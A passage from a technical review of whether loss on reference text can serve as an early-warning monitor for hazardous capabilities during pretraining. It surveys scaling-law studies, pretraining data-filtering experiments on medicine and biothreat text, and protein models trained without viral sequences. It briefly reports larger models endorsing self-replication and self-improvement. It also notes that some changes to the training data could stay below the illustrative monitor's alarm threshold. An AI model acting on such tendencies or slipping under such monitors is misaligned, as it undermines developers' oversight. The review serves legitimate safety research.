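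These effects do not cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another makes the model's answer wrong if one of them overtakes the right option, but has no effect on the result if both stay far below it. The researchers also found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as models grow. This makes sense, since a model that has learned what answers to chemistry questions look like should assign more probability to all four options.

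Domain loss has the same limitation. It measures the probability the model assigns to the words in the reference corpus, but not the probability it assigns to plausible mistakes, such as the wrong temperature in a laboratory protocol. Part of any fall in domain loss could therefore come from the model learning how protocols are usually written, rather than how to distinguish working protocols from broken ones.

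### From computation to loss to accuracy

Held and colleagues show that accuracy can still be forecast fairly well if the test is set up carefully. They trained 255 models with budgets of 10^18 to 10^20 operations, 85 on each of three text collections. CommonPile contains openly licensed and public-domain material, DCLM Baseline contains filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with text that a model has rephrased. At each budget, they tried different combinations of model size and amount of text to find the one with the lowest loss.

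They forecast accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic test that other researchers had cited as a case of abilities emerging unpredictably. They first fitted a curve from computation to loss on the benchmark's answers, using only the best combination at each budget. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, using their own models and a larger one with 8 billion parameters. They checked the second curve on three families of public models left out of the fit (OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3), and accuracy followed loss reliably in these models too.

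Predicting loss first, and then the score from the loss, is useful because small models often score near chance, so their accuracy shows no trend to extrapolate, while their loss is already falling smoothly. The second step can also use models that other people have trained. Ruan and colleagues popularized this approach in 2024 under the name "observational scaling laws", fitting their curves to the published benchmark results of existing models. A monitor would need only the second step, because it measures the checkpoint's loss directly.

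The result depends heavily on how the test presents its questions. Held and colleagues compared three formats by their R², the share of the variation in loss that scale explains, and by the highest accuracy any model reached:

- When the model saw lettered options and they measured the probability of the correct letter, R² was 0.28 and the best accuracy was 82.0 percent.
- When they measured the probability of the answer's full text as a continuation of the question, R² was 0.68 but the best accuracy was only 57.7 percent.
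- When the model saw the lettered options and they measured the probability of the letter together with the full text, R² was 0.61 and the best accuracy was 81.3 percent.

The usual lettered format gives high scores but an erratic loss, possibly because predicting a single letter depends on handling a lettered list as well as on knowledge of the answer. Loss on whole documents falls smoothly without special formatting, so a reference corpus would largely avoid this problem. But the format matters when a developer tries to convert domain loss into a benchmark score. Even the smoothest of the three formats left about a third of the variation unexplained.

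Relative loss in the same models can change a lot even when nothing unusual is happening. In the models trained on Nemotron-CC, loss on MMLU's science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 bits per byte as the budget grew a hundredfold, while loss on its humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science loss therefore fell 20 percent, from 1.29 to 1.03. This drop was part of the ordinary trend, yet it was more than ten times the gap that set off the illustrative alarm in the previous section. Gaps between subjects narrowed with all three collections. With CommonPile, loss on every subject group ended within 5 percent of loss on science and mathematics, but with DCLM Baseline, humanities loss was still 12 percent higher.

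Held and colleagues also report results for "AI risk", using 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had generated with a model. They measured the average probability of answers in line with behaviours such as self-replication or resisting correction. Larger models were more likely to endorse statements about self-improvement, influence and self-replication, but generally not statements about scheming or resisting correction. These results measure agreement with statements, not dangerous capabilities. A model could agree that it would like to copy itself without knowing anything about computer security, or know a lot about computer security and disagree.

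### What changes within a single run

The humanities ratio dropped across models that differed in both size and amount of training text. But in a single training run, which is what a monitor would watch, the number of parameters stays the same and only the number of tokens grows. Held and colleagues separated the effects of model size and amount of training text in an experiment on varieties of English, which is probably the most relevant evidence in the study.

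The study compared each country's loss with that for American English, using the written part of the International Corpus of English, which contains comparable texts from different countries. Scaling up models in the usual way lowered loss for every variety, but at different rates. For each tenfold increase in computation, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percent for Canadian English, hardly changed for Singaporean English, and widened by 0.3 to 0.8 percent for Nigerian English. Varieties with more speakers online when the corpus was collected improved faster, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across the ten varieties.

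They then kept the model size at 40 million parameters and increased the amount of training text. Every variety improved, but this time the gaps between them barely changed. When they instead increased the model size and kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps shifted much as they had in the original experiment.

If the same were true of technical subjects, relative loss would be nearly flat during a normal run, giving a monitor a simple baseline. Any sustained departure from that baseline would deserve attention, since ordinary progress could not explain it. The developer would still need to forecast the starting level for each new model, because a larger model may begin with a different relative loss from its predecessor.

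The same finding suggests that relative loss has a serious weakness. If a model improves at virology and everything else at the same rate, relative loss will not change, however good at virology the model becomes. Relative loss would then mostly detect changes in the training text, such as added biology papers, and would miss a dangerous skill that came from general improvement. To catch such a skill, a developer would also have to track domain loss itself and compare it with the level at which earlier models acquired the skill. That forecast depends on the accuracy of the S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark score.

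The parallel curves are weak evidence so far because they come from one very small model, with 40 million parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters is 2,500 times as large. Varieties of English also differ mainly in vocabulary, spelling and local references, whereas virology has concepts that build on one another. A large model might learn those concepts in bursts that the small model never could.

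### Choosing the text and weighting its tokens

Several groups have tried to predict scores more accurately from loss by changing the text they measure it on. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions of several benchmarks in the same domain, such as intermediate mathematics. One language model extracts the concepts behind the questions, and a search tool finds related passages in a large collection of web text. A second model discards irrelevant passages, and the first rewrites the rest into new explanations, problems and solutions. This produced about 86,000 texts covering six domains and 16 benchmarks.

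The researchers measured the loss of various public models on these texts and fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to the models' average scores in each domain. In the knowledge domain, which included MMLU and two Chinese equivalents, the typical error was about 2.6 percentage points. (The paper gives mean squared errors, and the figures here are their square roots.) The error was 4.8 points when they used the web passages without rewriting them, and 8.5 points when they used the benchmark questions with the answers filled in. These are errors on the same scores the curve was fitted to, so forecasts for new models would probably be worse.

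The poor result for the benchmark's own questions suggests that copying the form of a test is a bad way to measure the knowledge behind it. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they built one set of texts from a single mathematics benchmark and another from the whole domain. Loss on the domain-wide set predicted scores better both within intermediate mathematics and in other domains. These results favour building a pathogen corpus from many kinds of document over imitating one well-known biology test.

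They also trained a model on 1 trillion tokens, raised the share of synthetic text, and trained it on another trillion. Loss on text resembling the training data shifted abruptly at the switch, so a curve fitted to the first half no longer fit the second. Loss on the SuperValid texts kept nearly the same relation to scores throughout. A reference corpus would have the same advantage of being independent of the training mixture. But adding a large amount of text from the monitored field would be a harder test than changing the share of synthetic text.

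The study has limits that matter for hazardous subjects. The researchers built the texts from the same benchmarks whose scores they predicted, which should favour a close match. They compared models by loss per token even though the models split text differently, and they left out security as a domain. Applying their method to pathogens would also mean asking a model to write thousands of explanations and worked solutions about them, and that collection would be far more dangerous than one made of existing papers. The error of 4.8 points for unrewritten passages may therefore be a better guide to how accurately a real reference corpus could predict scores.

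Another approach keeps the text and gives some tokens more weight than others. In an ordinary average, a comma counts as much as the one word that shows whether the model has followed an argument. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, multiply the loss on each token by a weight and average the results:

capability score = −(1/N) × Σ w(i) × ln p(token i | all earlier tokens),

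where w(i) is the weight of token i and N is the length of the text in characters. A small language model with one additional trainable layer proposes the weights. The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve from the weighted loss to benchmark scores, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat. On a puzzle in which people swap coloured balls, the highest weights went to tokens that the model could predict only by keeping track of the swaps.

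They fitted the weights on smaller models and tested them on models with 20 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the weighted loss with the plain average loss over all tokens and with the loss on the correct answers alone. The errors below are again square roots of the published figures, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain loss | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
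| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese knowledge) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

Weighting reduced the error by well over half on five of the six benchmarks and increased it slightly on HellaSwag. Plain loss has such large errors that it is nearly useless for comparing different families of models. The errors might be much smaller within one developer's training runs, since Ge and colleagues attribute the failure of the correct-answer loss to differences in training data between families.

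Their last experiment is closer to what a monitor would do. They trained two series of their own models on different mixtures of data, and added the early checkpoints of both to the public models used for fitting the weights. They could then predict the later scores of the series reserved for testing with a typical error of about 1 point. They needed only 550 short texts, which suggests that a small, well-weighted corpus may be enough. But setting the weights for a hazardous field would require many earlier models' scores on benchmarks for that field, and the weighted loss would miss whatever those benchmarks fail to measure.

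Most of these benchmarks ask for a short answer, while many dangerous tasks require a long sequence of correct steps. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) came closer to such tasks by having the Pythia models write out solutions to 128 problems each from GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. They measured how often at least one of k attempts succeeded, then tried to predict this rate from the amount of training computation, from the model's size and the amount of training text, or from the probability that the model gave to a reference solution.

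With computation alone, the fitted curve became stable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the largest one. With reference solutions, models using about a hundred-thousandth of the computation gave nearly the same curve as the full set. But all three methods had similar forecast errors for the largest model, and the one based on reference solutions did slightly worse when k was large. A developer might therefore learn the relation between loss and success from models that use little computation, but these results give no reason to expect a more precise forecast.

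### When one curve fits every run

A developer would like to estimate the curve from loss to score once and use it for every later run. Some evidence suggests this could work. Qin and colleagues trained some models on fresh text, some on text repeated many times, and others on text mixed with paraphrases of itself. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, all the runs fell on a single curve. They concluded that loss predicts capability whatever the training setting. But every run used the same source corpus, so the experiment could not show whether the curve stays the same when the subject matter changes.

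*Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues' study of the limits of extrapolation, states that condition explicitly. It assumes that models with equal loss have equal capabilities when their pretraining data is the same, even if nobody knows in advance what those capabilities are. The assumption comes from *LLMs on the Line*, a study of more than 6,000 checkpoints in which, as noted earlier, training data mattered most. Even removing duplicates from one collection shifted the curve slightly.

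In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the results of Gadre and colleagues on 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39 percent) improved in the smooth, predictable way that forecasters usually assume. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

They also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between models. One example used CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When the researchers measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to do better on CoQA at a given loss than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do better, although the models and their scores were the same.

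CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. A monitor could easily have the same problem late in a training run, when loss falls slowly and several weeks of checkpoints may differ by only a few hundredths of a nat.

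Held and colleagues argue that such irregularities come largely from prompt formats and all-or-nothing scoring, and their own results with MMLU support this. The analysis behind the 39 percent figure is also a little strict, because it counts a sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular, while Held's method fits that shape. But these explanations work less well for tasks where scores fall or show no trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods may help. Until such methods exist, a developer has to check the relation between loss and score separately for each benchmark, and again after any large change in the training data.

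### Calibration and lead time for hazardous skills

A developer might need to predict whether a model will score closer to GPT-4o or to human experts on the laboratory-protocol test in METR's template, where GPT-4o scored about 22 points below the experts. The developer could usually do this with a forecast whose typical error is 4 to 8 points, as in the better results above, but not with one whose error is 15 to 27 points. Good calibration therefore seems possible, but only with well-chosen text, earlier models to fit the curve to, and training data similar to that of those models.

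Lead time depends on the shape of the curve. The one that Sun and colleagues use can be written as

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(s × (L − m))),

where L is the loss, c is the score from guessing, m is the loss at the middle of the curve and s sets how steep it is. Take a four-option test, so that c is 0.25, and suppose for illustration that s is 10 and m is 2.00 nats. At a loss of 2.50 nats, the model scores 25.5 percent. If its loss unexpectedly drops to 2.44, a sensitive monitor could raise an alarm, but the score rises by only 0.4 points. On a test with 200 questions, nobody could distinguish the model from one that guesses until it scored about 31 percent, which on this curve happens at a loss of 2.24 nats.

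Under the simple power law with an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 2.44 to 2.24 nats takes about 5.5 times as much computation. If the alarm came 10 percent of the way through the run, the benchmark would show the improvement at around 55 percent, which would be a long warning. If the alarm came at 20 percent, the run would end before the score improved, and the developer could not tell from the benchmark whether the alarm had been right. The warning would be much shorter for a model already near the steep part of the curve, where a small fall in loss and a clear rise in the score happen almost together.

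Loss can keep falling while a benchmark score stays flat. *LLMs on the Line* reports that a model with the Mamba design never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers fell along the same kind of power law as on other tests. The paper measured loss on the benchmark's own answers rather than on a separate corpus, so a developer who already has a hazardous benchmark could get some of the same early warning by recording the probability of each correct answer, without assembling any documents. The argument for a reference corpus is that it covers more of the field than a few hundred questions can, and Sun and colleagues provide some support for that in harmless subjects.

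It is uncertain how much of this applies to dangerous skills. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology work in the same way as MMLU, so the effect of wrong answers and the flat start of the curve should apply to them too. The forecasts may be less reliable, however, because the most accurate ones concern broad subjects that training data covers well, while the relevant hazardous knowledge is narrow, rare on the web and sometimes filtered out. Training data is also the factor that most often disrupts the relationship between loss and score. The largest training run in the experiments by Held and colleagues used a millionth of the compute of a run of 10^26 operations, and they say it is unclear whether sudden gains become less common at the low losses of frontier models.

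Researchers can use ordinary benchmarks to test whether loss on a domain's text is a good substitute for a written exam in that domain. Finding out whether a model that passes the exam is dangerous takes bottleneck assessments and threat simulations, which would be run sooner if the loss set off an alarm.

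## Experiments that remove a subject from the pretraining text

In the studies in the previous section, models with lower loss usually had more parameters or more training text, so their higher test scores might have come from general improvement. To isolate knowledge of one subject, other researchers train one model on ordinary text and a second on the same text with the subject removed, keeping the rest of the training as similar as they can. If domain loss tracks knowledge of the subject, it should be higher in the second model, while general loss should hardly change. The second model should also do worse on tests of that subject and about as well on other tests.

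These researchers wanted to know whether a model that never reads dangerous material is safer, and most of them used loss as one measure of what the model had failed to learn. They were not testing a warning system, but their results are still relevant to the proposal's weakest step, which is inferring capability from loss.

### Medicine as a proxy domain

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, could not train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a proxy domain and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted the models to keep. Medicine suits this purpose because it requires a lot of specific knowledge and has many exams. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, but excluded public health, psychology and general biochemistry.

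The models were trained on educational web pages, since even the largest of them did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. A classifier marked the medical material, and the experiments tested three ways of keeping the models from learning it. Document filtering drops whole pages. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but never trains it to predict them. Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see it.

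For each method, and for unfiltered text, they trained a series of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured medical loss on PubMed papers, biology loss on bioRxiv papers, and general loss on papers from arXiv and PhilPapers, which mostly cover physics, mathematics, computing and philosophy. They removed documents on the wrong subject from these texts, then removed individual tokens unrelated to the subject so that ordinary English wouldn't dilute the result.

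A gap in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted it into a compute slowdown, using the same idea as the effective-compute conversion. They plotted the unfiltered models' medical loss against their training compute, then found the point on that curve where the loss matched the filtered model's. The slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute at that point. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

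The larger figure is probably less precise than it looks. The models were trained on amounts of text proportional to their size, so the largest used nearly 900 times as much computation as the smallest. A seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation is well below what the smallest model used, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the range of models tested. This doesn't affect the ordering of the methods or the finding that both token and document filtering had a larger effect on bigger models.

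### Loss compared with exams and free answers

Rathi and Radford then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, one from India and one from the United States, while the unfiltered model did substantially better. In other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, except that those with token filtering did slightly worse in biology.

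They also had the models answer health questions that people often search for, and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the answers. With token filtering, the answers were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's (as little as a twentieth, according to one chart caption). When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Document filtering had a milder effect.

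All three measures therefore moved in the expected direction, but they gave different estimates of the size of the change. On the Indian exam, the model trained with document filtering and the one trained with token removal both scored near chance, although their compute slowdowns differed by a factor of more than 200. Once a model is guessing, losing more knowledge doesn't lower its exam score. The free answers and the loss still differed between the two models.

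A monitor would look for the reverse, a fall in loss as a model learns the subject, and it gives early warning only if that fall comes before exam scores rise above chance. Rathi and Radford report a similar result in a footnote. Their smaller models, even the unfiltered ones, were too weak for benchmark scores to be informative, but loss on medical text still separated filtered from unfiltered models. This is the most direct support for a lead time in any of these experiments, though it comes from separate models of different sizes rather than one model at successive checkpoints.

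They also give a reason to distrust loss here, calling it "privileged" by loss masking because masking acts directly on what loss measures. Training on medical tokens lowers the loss on them, and masking switches that training off, so the loss on those tokens will almost certainly be higher whatever the model has learned about medicine from reading them. They therefore added the exams and the free answers. The same problem would arise if a developer added virology papers to the training text, since part of the fall in loss would come from learning how such papers are written.

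### Loss on the correct answers

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical set-up with models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, but recorded the loss on the correct answers to medical exam questions instead of accuracy. They first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up a fifth of all tokens. This raised the loss on medical answers by 1.24 to 1.39 across four model sizes, while the loss on general questions changed by at most 0.10. Loss on PubMed papers also rose, so loss on documents and loss on exam answers moved together, even in models too small for an ordinary exam. This is weaker evidence than the free answers, because both measures are losses and could share the same faults.

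The results also suggest that relative loss can mislead. In the smallest models, removing the documents raised loss on biology papers 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as it raised loss on medical papers. The ratio of medical loss to biology loss would probably have fallen, suggesting that the model had become relatively better at medicine even though medicine had been removed from its training. General loss was slightly lower than before, so dividing medical loss by general loss would have correctly shown that the model had become relatively worse at medicine. Biology loss may have risen so much partly because the cut of one fifth also removed a good deal of biology. Even so, a neighbouring field can be too closely related to serve as a baseline. A developer tracking loss on a virology corpus would do well to compare it with loss on general text and on several neighbouring fields, some closer to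 virology than others.

Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment combined removal with adjustments, made at intervals during training, that worsened the model's predictions of medical text. In one version, loss on PubMed papers rose by 25 nats. A model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would do far better, with a total loss of 11.5 nats. Yet nearly all of the extra loss in such versions disappeared after a little further training, so a very high loss does not prove that the knowledge is absent. A developer using methods like this would need to measure domain loss before applying them, and should not be reassured by a high loss afterwards.

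### Removing text about biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the real concern by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The simplest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. A gentler version passed those documents to a classifier, which restored many of them. EleutherAI, the research group behind the models, stresses in a shorter account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that the models differed only in their data, so any difference in what they could do must have come from the filtering.

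The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Many of the questions can be answered without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version that presented the options to the model separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability.

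| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related questions, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% |
| Threat-related questions, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5–57.9% |

The filtering worked, and general ability stayed about the same. But the two versions of the test give different estimates of how much the filtered models know. The models did no better than guessing when they could not see the answer options and clearly better when they could, perhaps because seeing the options let them rule some out.

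The drop on the first test is also small, at 6 to 9 points, for a filter that removed most of a subject. With 868 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the errors are independent. If the filtering had changed the models' knowledge a third as much, the change might well have been undetectable on the benchmark. It might have been detectable in domain loss, but the paper reports accuracy, not loss on the removed subject, even though the version without options already required calculating the probability of every answer. The researchers have released most of the models with intermediate checkpoints, so another group could measure loss on biology papers throughout training and see whether it differed between the models before the scores did.

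Another experiment shows a limit that better measurement would not fix. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance when they saw only the question, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had kept them from learning the facts, but they could still read and reason about a technical passage.

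Domain loss on bare documents mostly measures what the model has stored in its parameters. Many current models can search the web, so a model that has never learned a protocol may still be able to find and explain it. A monitor would then record a reassuringly high loss for a model that could help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could have run the same search without the model, so the added danger may be limited when the material is easy to find. This argument is weaker for material that is easy to find but hard to understand, because the model may also be able to explain it.

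### Subjects that make up a sliver of the training text

Medicine is a favourable proxy in one respect, because it is common. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18 percent of their training documents as medical. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised body of code. Each made up only about 0.25 percent of the text. They mainly wanted to store each subject in a detachable part of the network, but they also compared this method with ordinary filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

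The general text included ordinary arXiv papers processed in the same way as the specialised ones, so a model trained without virology was still trained on scientific papers in the same format. Any remaining gap in loss should therefore mostly reflect the subject rather than the format. A monitor's matched corpus has the same purpose.

Roland and colleagues also convert loss into compute, but they start from a single training run. They fit a curve to the unfiltered model's loss during training on a subject such as virology, and find the step at which the curve reaches the filtered model's final loss. The compute ratio is that step as a fraction of the whole run. A ratio of 0.5 means that the filtered model finished with the same loss the unfiltered model had halfway through training. This is closer to what someone monitoring training would see than a comparison between finished models of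 different sizes.

The gap on removed subjects widened as the models grew, as it had for medicine. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model improves at virology mainly by learning general features of language, which it can learn from any text. A larger model would have already learned those, so more of its further improvement would have to come from learning virology itself. If so, domain loss should become a more specific measure of knowledge in frontier-scale models. However, they trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

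They also found that detaching the part of the network that held a subject raised the loss mainly on a sparse set of specialised tokens. This fits the evidence from weighted losses in the previous section.

The study has no exams or written answers, however. Roland and colleagues call loss a strong predictor of performance on other tasks but concede that it "may not give a complete picture". The evidence therefore has an awkward hole in it. The experiments that measured both loss and performance used medicine, while the ones on more sensitive subjects measured one or the other. (Researchers have run related experiments on models of biological sequences, among them *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which treats it as an open question whether the trend with size carries over.)

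### From large removals to small changes

Removing a subject is such a drastic change that any sensible measure of medical knowledge would show that a model trained without medical text knows less medicine. A monitor has to detect much smaller, unplanned changes. Under the simple power law used earlier, with an exponent of 0.05, a 30-fold slowdown raises the loss by about 19 percent, and a 7,000-fold slowdown raises it by about 56 percent. The illustrative monitor was meant to detect a change of 2.8 percent.

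A few experiments varied how much text on the subject remained, which makes them more useful for judging sensitivity. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens so that the filter missed some medical text. A small increase in errors made an otherwise accurate filter much less effective, but made little difference to one that was already poor. In another test, they began filtering only after 40 percent of training, and the compute slowdown shrank by about a factor of ten. Both results suggest that the first portion of text on a subject lowers the loss a great deal and that later portions lower it less.

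An experiment by Roland and colleagues suggests that a developer could double the amount of virology in the training text without setting off the illustrative monitor. They labelled only half of the training data, so the filtered models were still trained on roughly half of the text that was meant to be withheld. The models' compute ratio on the withheld subjects was 0.85, so training on the other half as well would have been equivalent to only about 1.2 times the computation. The monitor needed a jump equivalent to about 1.8 times. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the monitor follows a single run and the compute ratio compares whole runs.

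If hazardous subjects behave in the same way, a monitor would be most sensitive in models whose developers already filter those subjects out. A batch of papers that slipped past the filter should lower the domain loss noticeably, whereas in a model trained on the unfiltered open literature, the drop from the same batch might be too small to distinguish from noise.

These graded experiments measured only loss, so they cannot show whether a small change in loss goes with a small change in what the model can do. They also all withheld text, which does not imitate other ways a model might become more capable in a subject, such as getting better at reasoning about facts it had already learned. The researchers knew in advance which models had missed the subject and never had to decide whether a surprising loss was worth acting on, so their results give no false-alarm rate.

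## Experiments with protein and genome models trained without viral sequences

Researchers who build models of biological sequences have measured both loss and performance on real viruses, which none of the text experiments did for a hazardous subject. Their models cannot explain a laboratory protocol to a novice, so the results apply only partly to chatbots.

### Models that predict sequences

A protein is a chain built from 20 standard kinds of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict those letters much as a text model predicts words. A genome model does the same with the four letters of DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a genome model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA.

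Many protein models fill in gaps instead of predicting what comes next. To measure the loss, the tester hides one amino acid at a time, shows the model the rest of the chain on both sides, and records the probability it gives to the hidden one:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(amino acid i | all the others).

A model that guessed evenly among the 20 kinds would have a loss of ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

A low loss is more directly useful here than in text. Evolution discards most sequences that do not work, so a model that has learned which sequences occur in nature has also learned something about which ones function. To predict the effect of a mutation, researchers compare two of the model's probabilities:

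score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid).

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation damages the protein. The loss and the prediction are computed directly from the same kind of probability, without exam questions or written answers.

Developers and outside testers already use loss on viral sequences as a measure of hazardous knowledge. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) report in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that the developers then examined the model's perplexity on such viruses, among other tests. Wei and colleagues' own test suite measures perplexity on about 10 million sequences from human-infecting viruses, and also tests how well a model predicts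 virulence and the effects of mutations.

The exclusion weakened both Evo 2's language modelling and its predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when users asked for the excluded viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also removed a large set of viral sequences. Its predictions of mutation effects became much worse for viral proteins and hardly changed for others. But almost any measure should get worse when a whole subject is removed from the training data, so these results don't show how loss and skill change relative to each other. Finding that out would require training a series of comparable models.

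### Five model sizes, with and without viruses

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports such a series. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained versions of an existing protein model design, ESM-2, with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained every version for the same number of steps, on up to 49.5 million protein sequences.

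They prepared four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.11 percent of the sequences). The second removed those from families that infect any eukaryote (0.26 percent), and the third removed all viral proteins (0.88 percent). The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones (4.8 percent in total). At 3 billion parameters, they trained models only with the two widest filters and with no filter.

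The researchers set aside 3,000 non-viral proteins and 5,161 viral ones to measure loss. They divided the viral proteins into five non-overlapping groups to see which viruses a change in loss came from. They also searched the training data for near copies of the held-out proteins and removed them, as the holder of a reference corpus would have to do.

Besides measuring loss, they tested two skills. For mutation effects, they compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For contact prediction, they fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity and checked how often it correctly predicted which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds. The table compares models trained without any viral proteins with unfiltered models of the same size.

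| Parameters | Rise in viral loss (nats) | Change in mutation-effect correlation | Change in contact precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material fall |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material fall |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 |

The rise in loss on viral proteins was statistically significant at every model size, but the fall in mutation-effect correlation was significant only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models at every size. The gap in viral loss widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. Further training on the kinds of protein that were filtered out can restore most of the lost performance, so filtering alone does not secure a model that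 anyone can download.

### Whether the loss moved first

The 150-million-parameter models provide the best evidence for using loss as an early warning. Filtering raised their viral loss by 0.074 nats, about nine times the largest shift on non-viral proteins, but the researchers could not distinguish the fall in mutation-effect correlation from chance. Someone tracking only these two measures as the models grew would have noticed the missing knowledge in the loss first.

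Part of that lead comes from sample size. Maiwald and colleagues had 5,161 viral proteins for the loss, 1,403 for contact prediction and 31 viral datasets for mutation effects, and the three measures became significant in that order. The published p-value implies that the mutation-effect correlation at 150 million parameters would have had to fall by about 0.034 to be significant, so a real fall of 0.02 would have gone undetected. The larger sample is still a practical advantage of loss, because scoring another thousand proteins takes little compute, while each new mutation dataset requires a laboratory experiment.

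Filtering barely changed the correlation in the two smallest models, probably because they had little skill to lose, like the small text models that were too weak for medical exams. Among the unfiltered models, the correlation on viral proteins was 0.196 higher for the largest model than for the smallest.

The loss result for the smallest model is less reliable. Its viral loss rose by 0.006 nats, which is smaller than some of the changes on non-viral proteins. The p-value is very small, but it accounts only for variation in the choice of test proteins, not for randomness in training, and the researchers trained just one model per setting.

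A calibration made at one model size may not hold at another. In the table, each 0.1 nats of extra loss lowered the correlation by about 0.026 at 150 million parameters (a very uncertain estimate), 0.054 at 650 million and 0.072 at 3 billion. A developer who applied the ratio from the 650-million-parameter model to the largest model would have underestimated the change in skill by about a quarter.

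These results compare finished models of different sizes, whereas a monitor would track one model during training. The researchers also tested copies of the 650-million-parameter models, saved every 25,000 training steps, on a separate held-out sample. A sixth of the way through training, the viral loss of the model trained without viruses was already 0.038 nats higher than that of the unfiltered model. By the end, the gap had grown to 0.107 nats.

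They report only the loss for those copies, so the lead time can't be determined from the experiment. Running the mutation and contact tests on six copies of each model would show whether the skills diverged later than the loss. Only the original team can easily do this, because it withheld the models' weights as a precaution.

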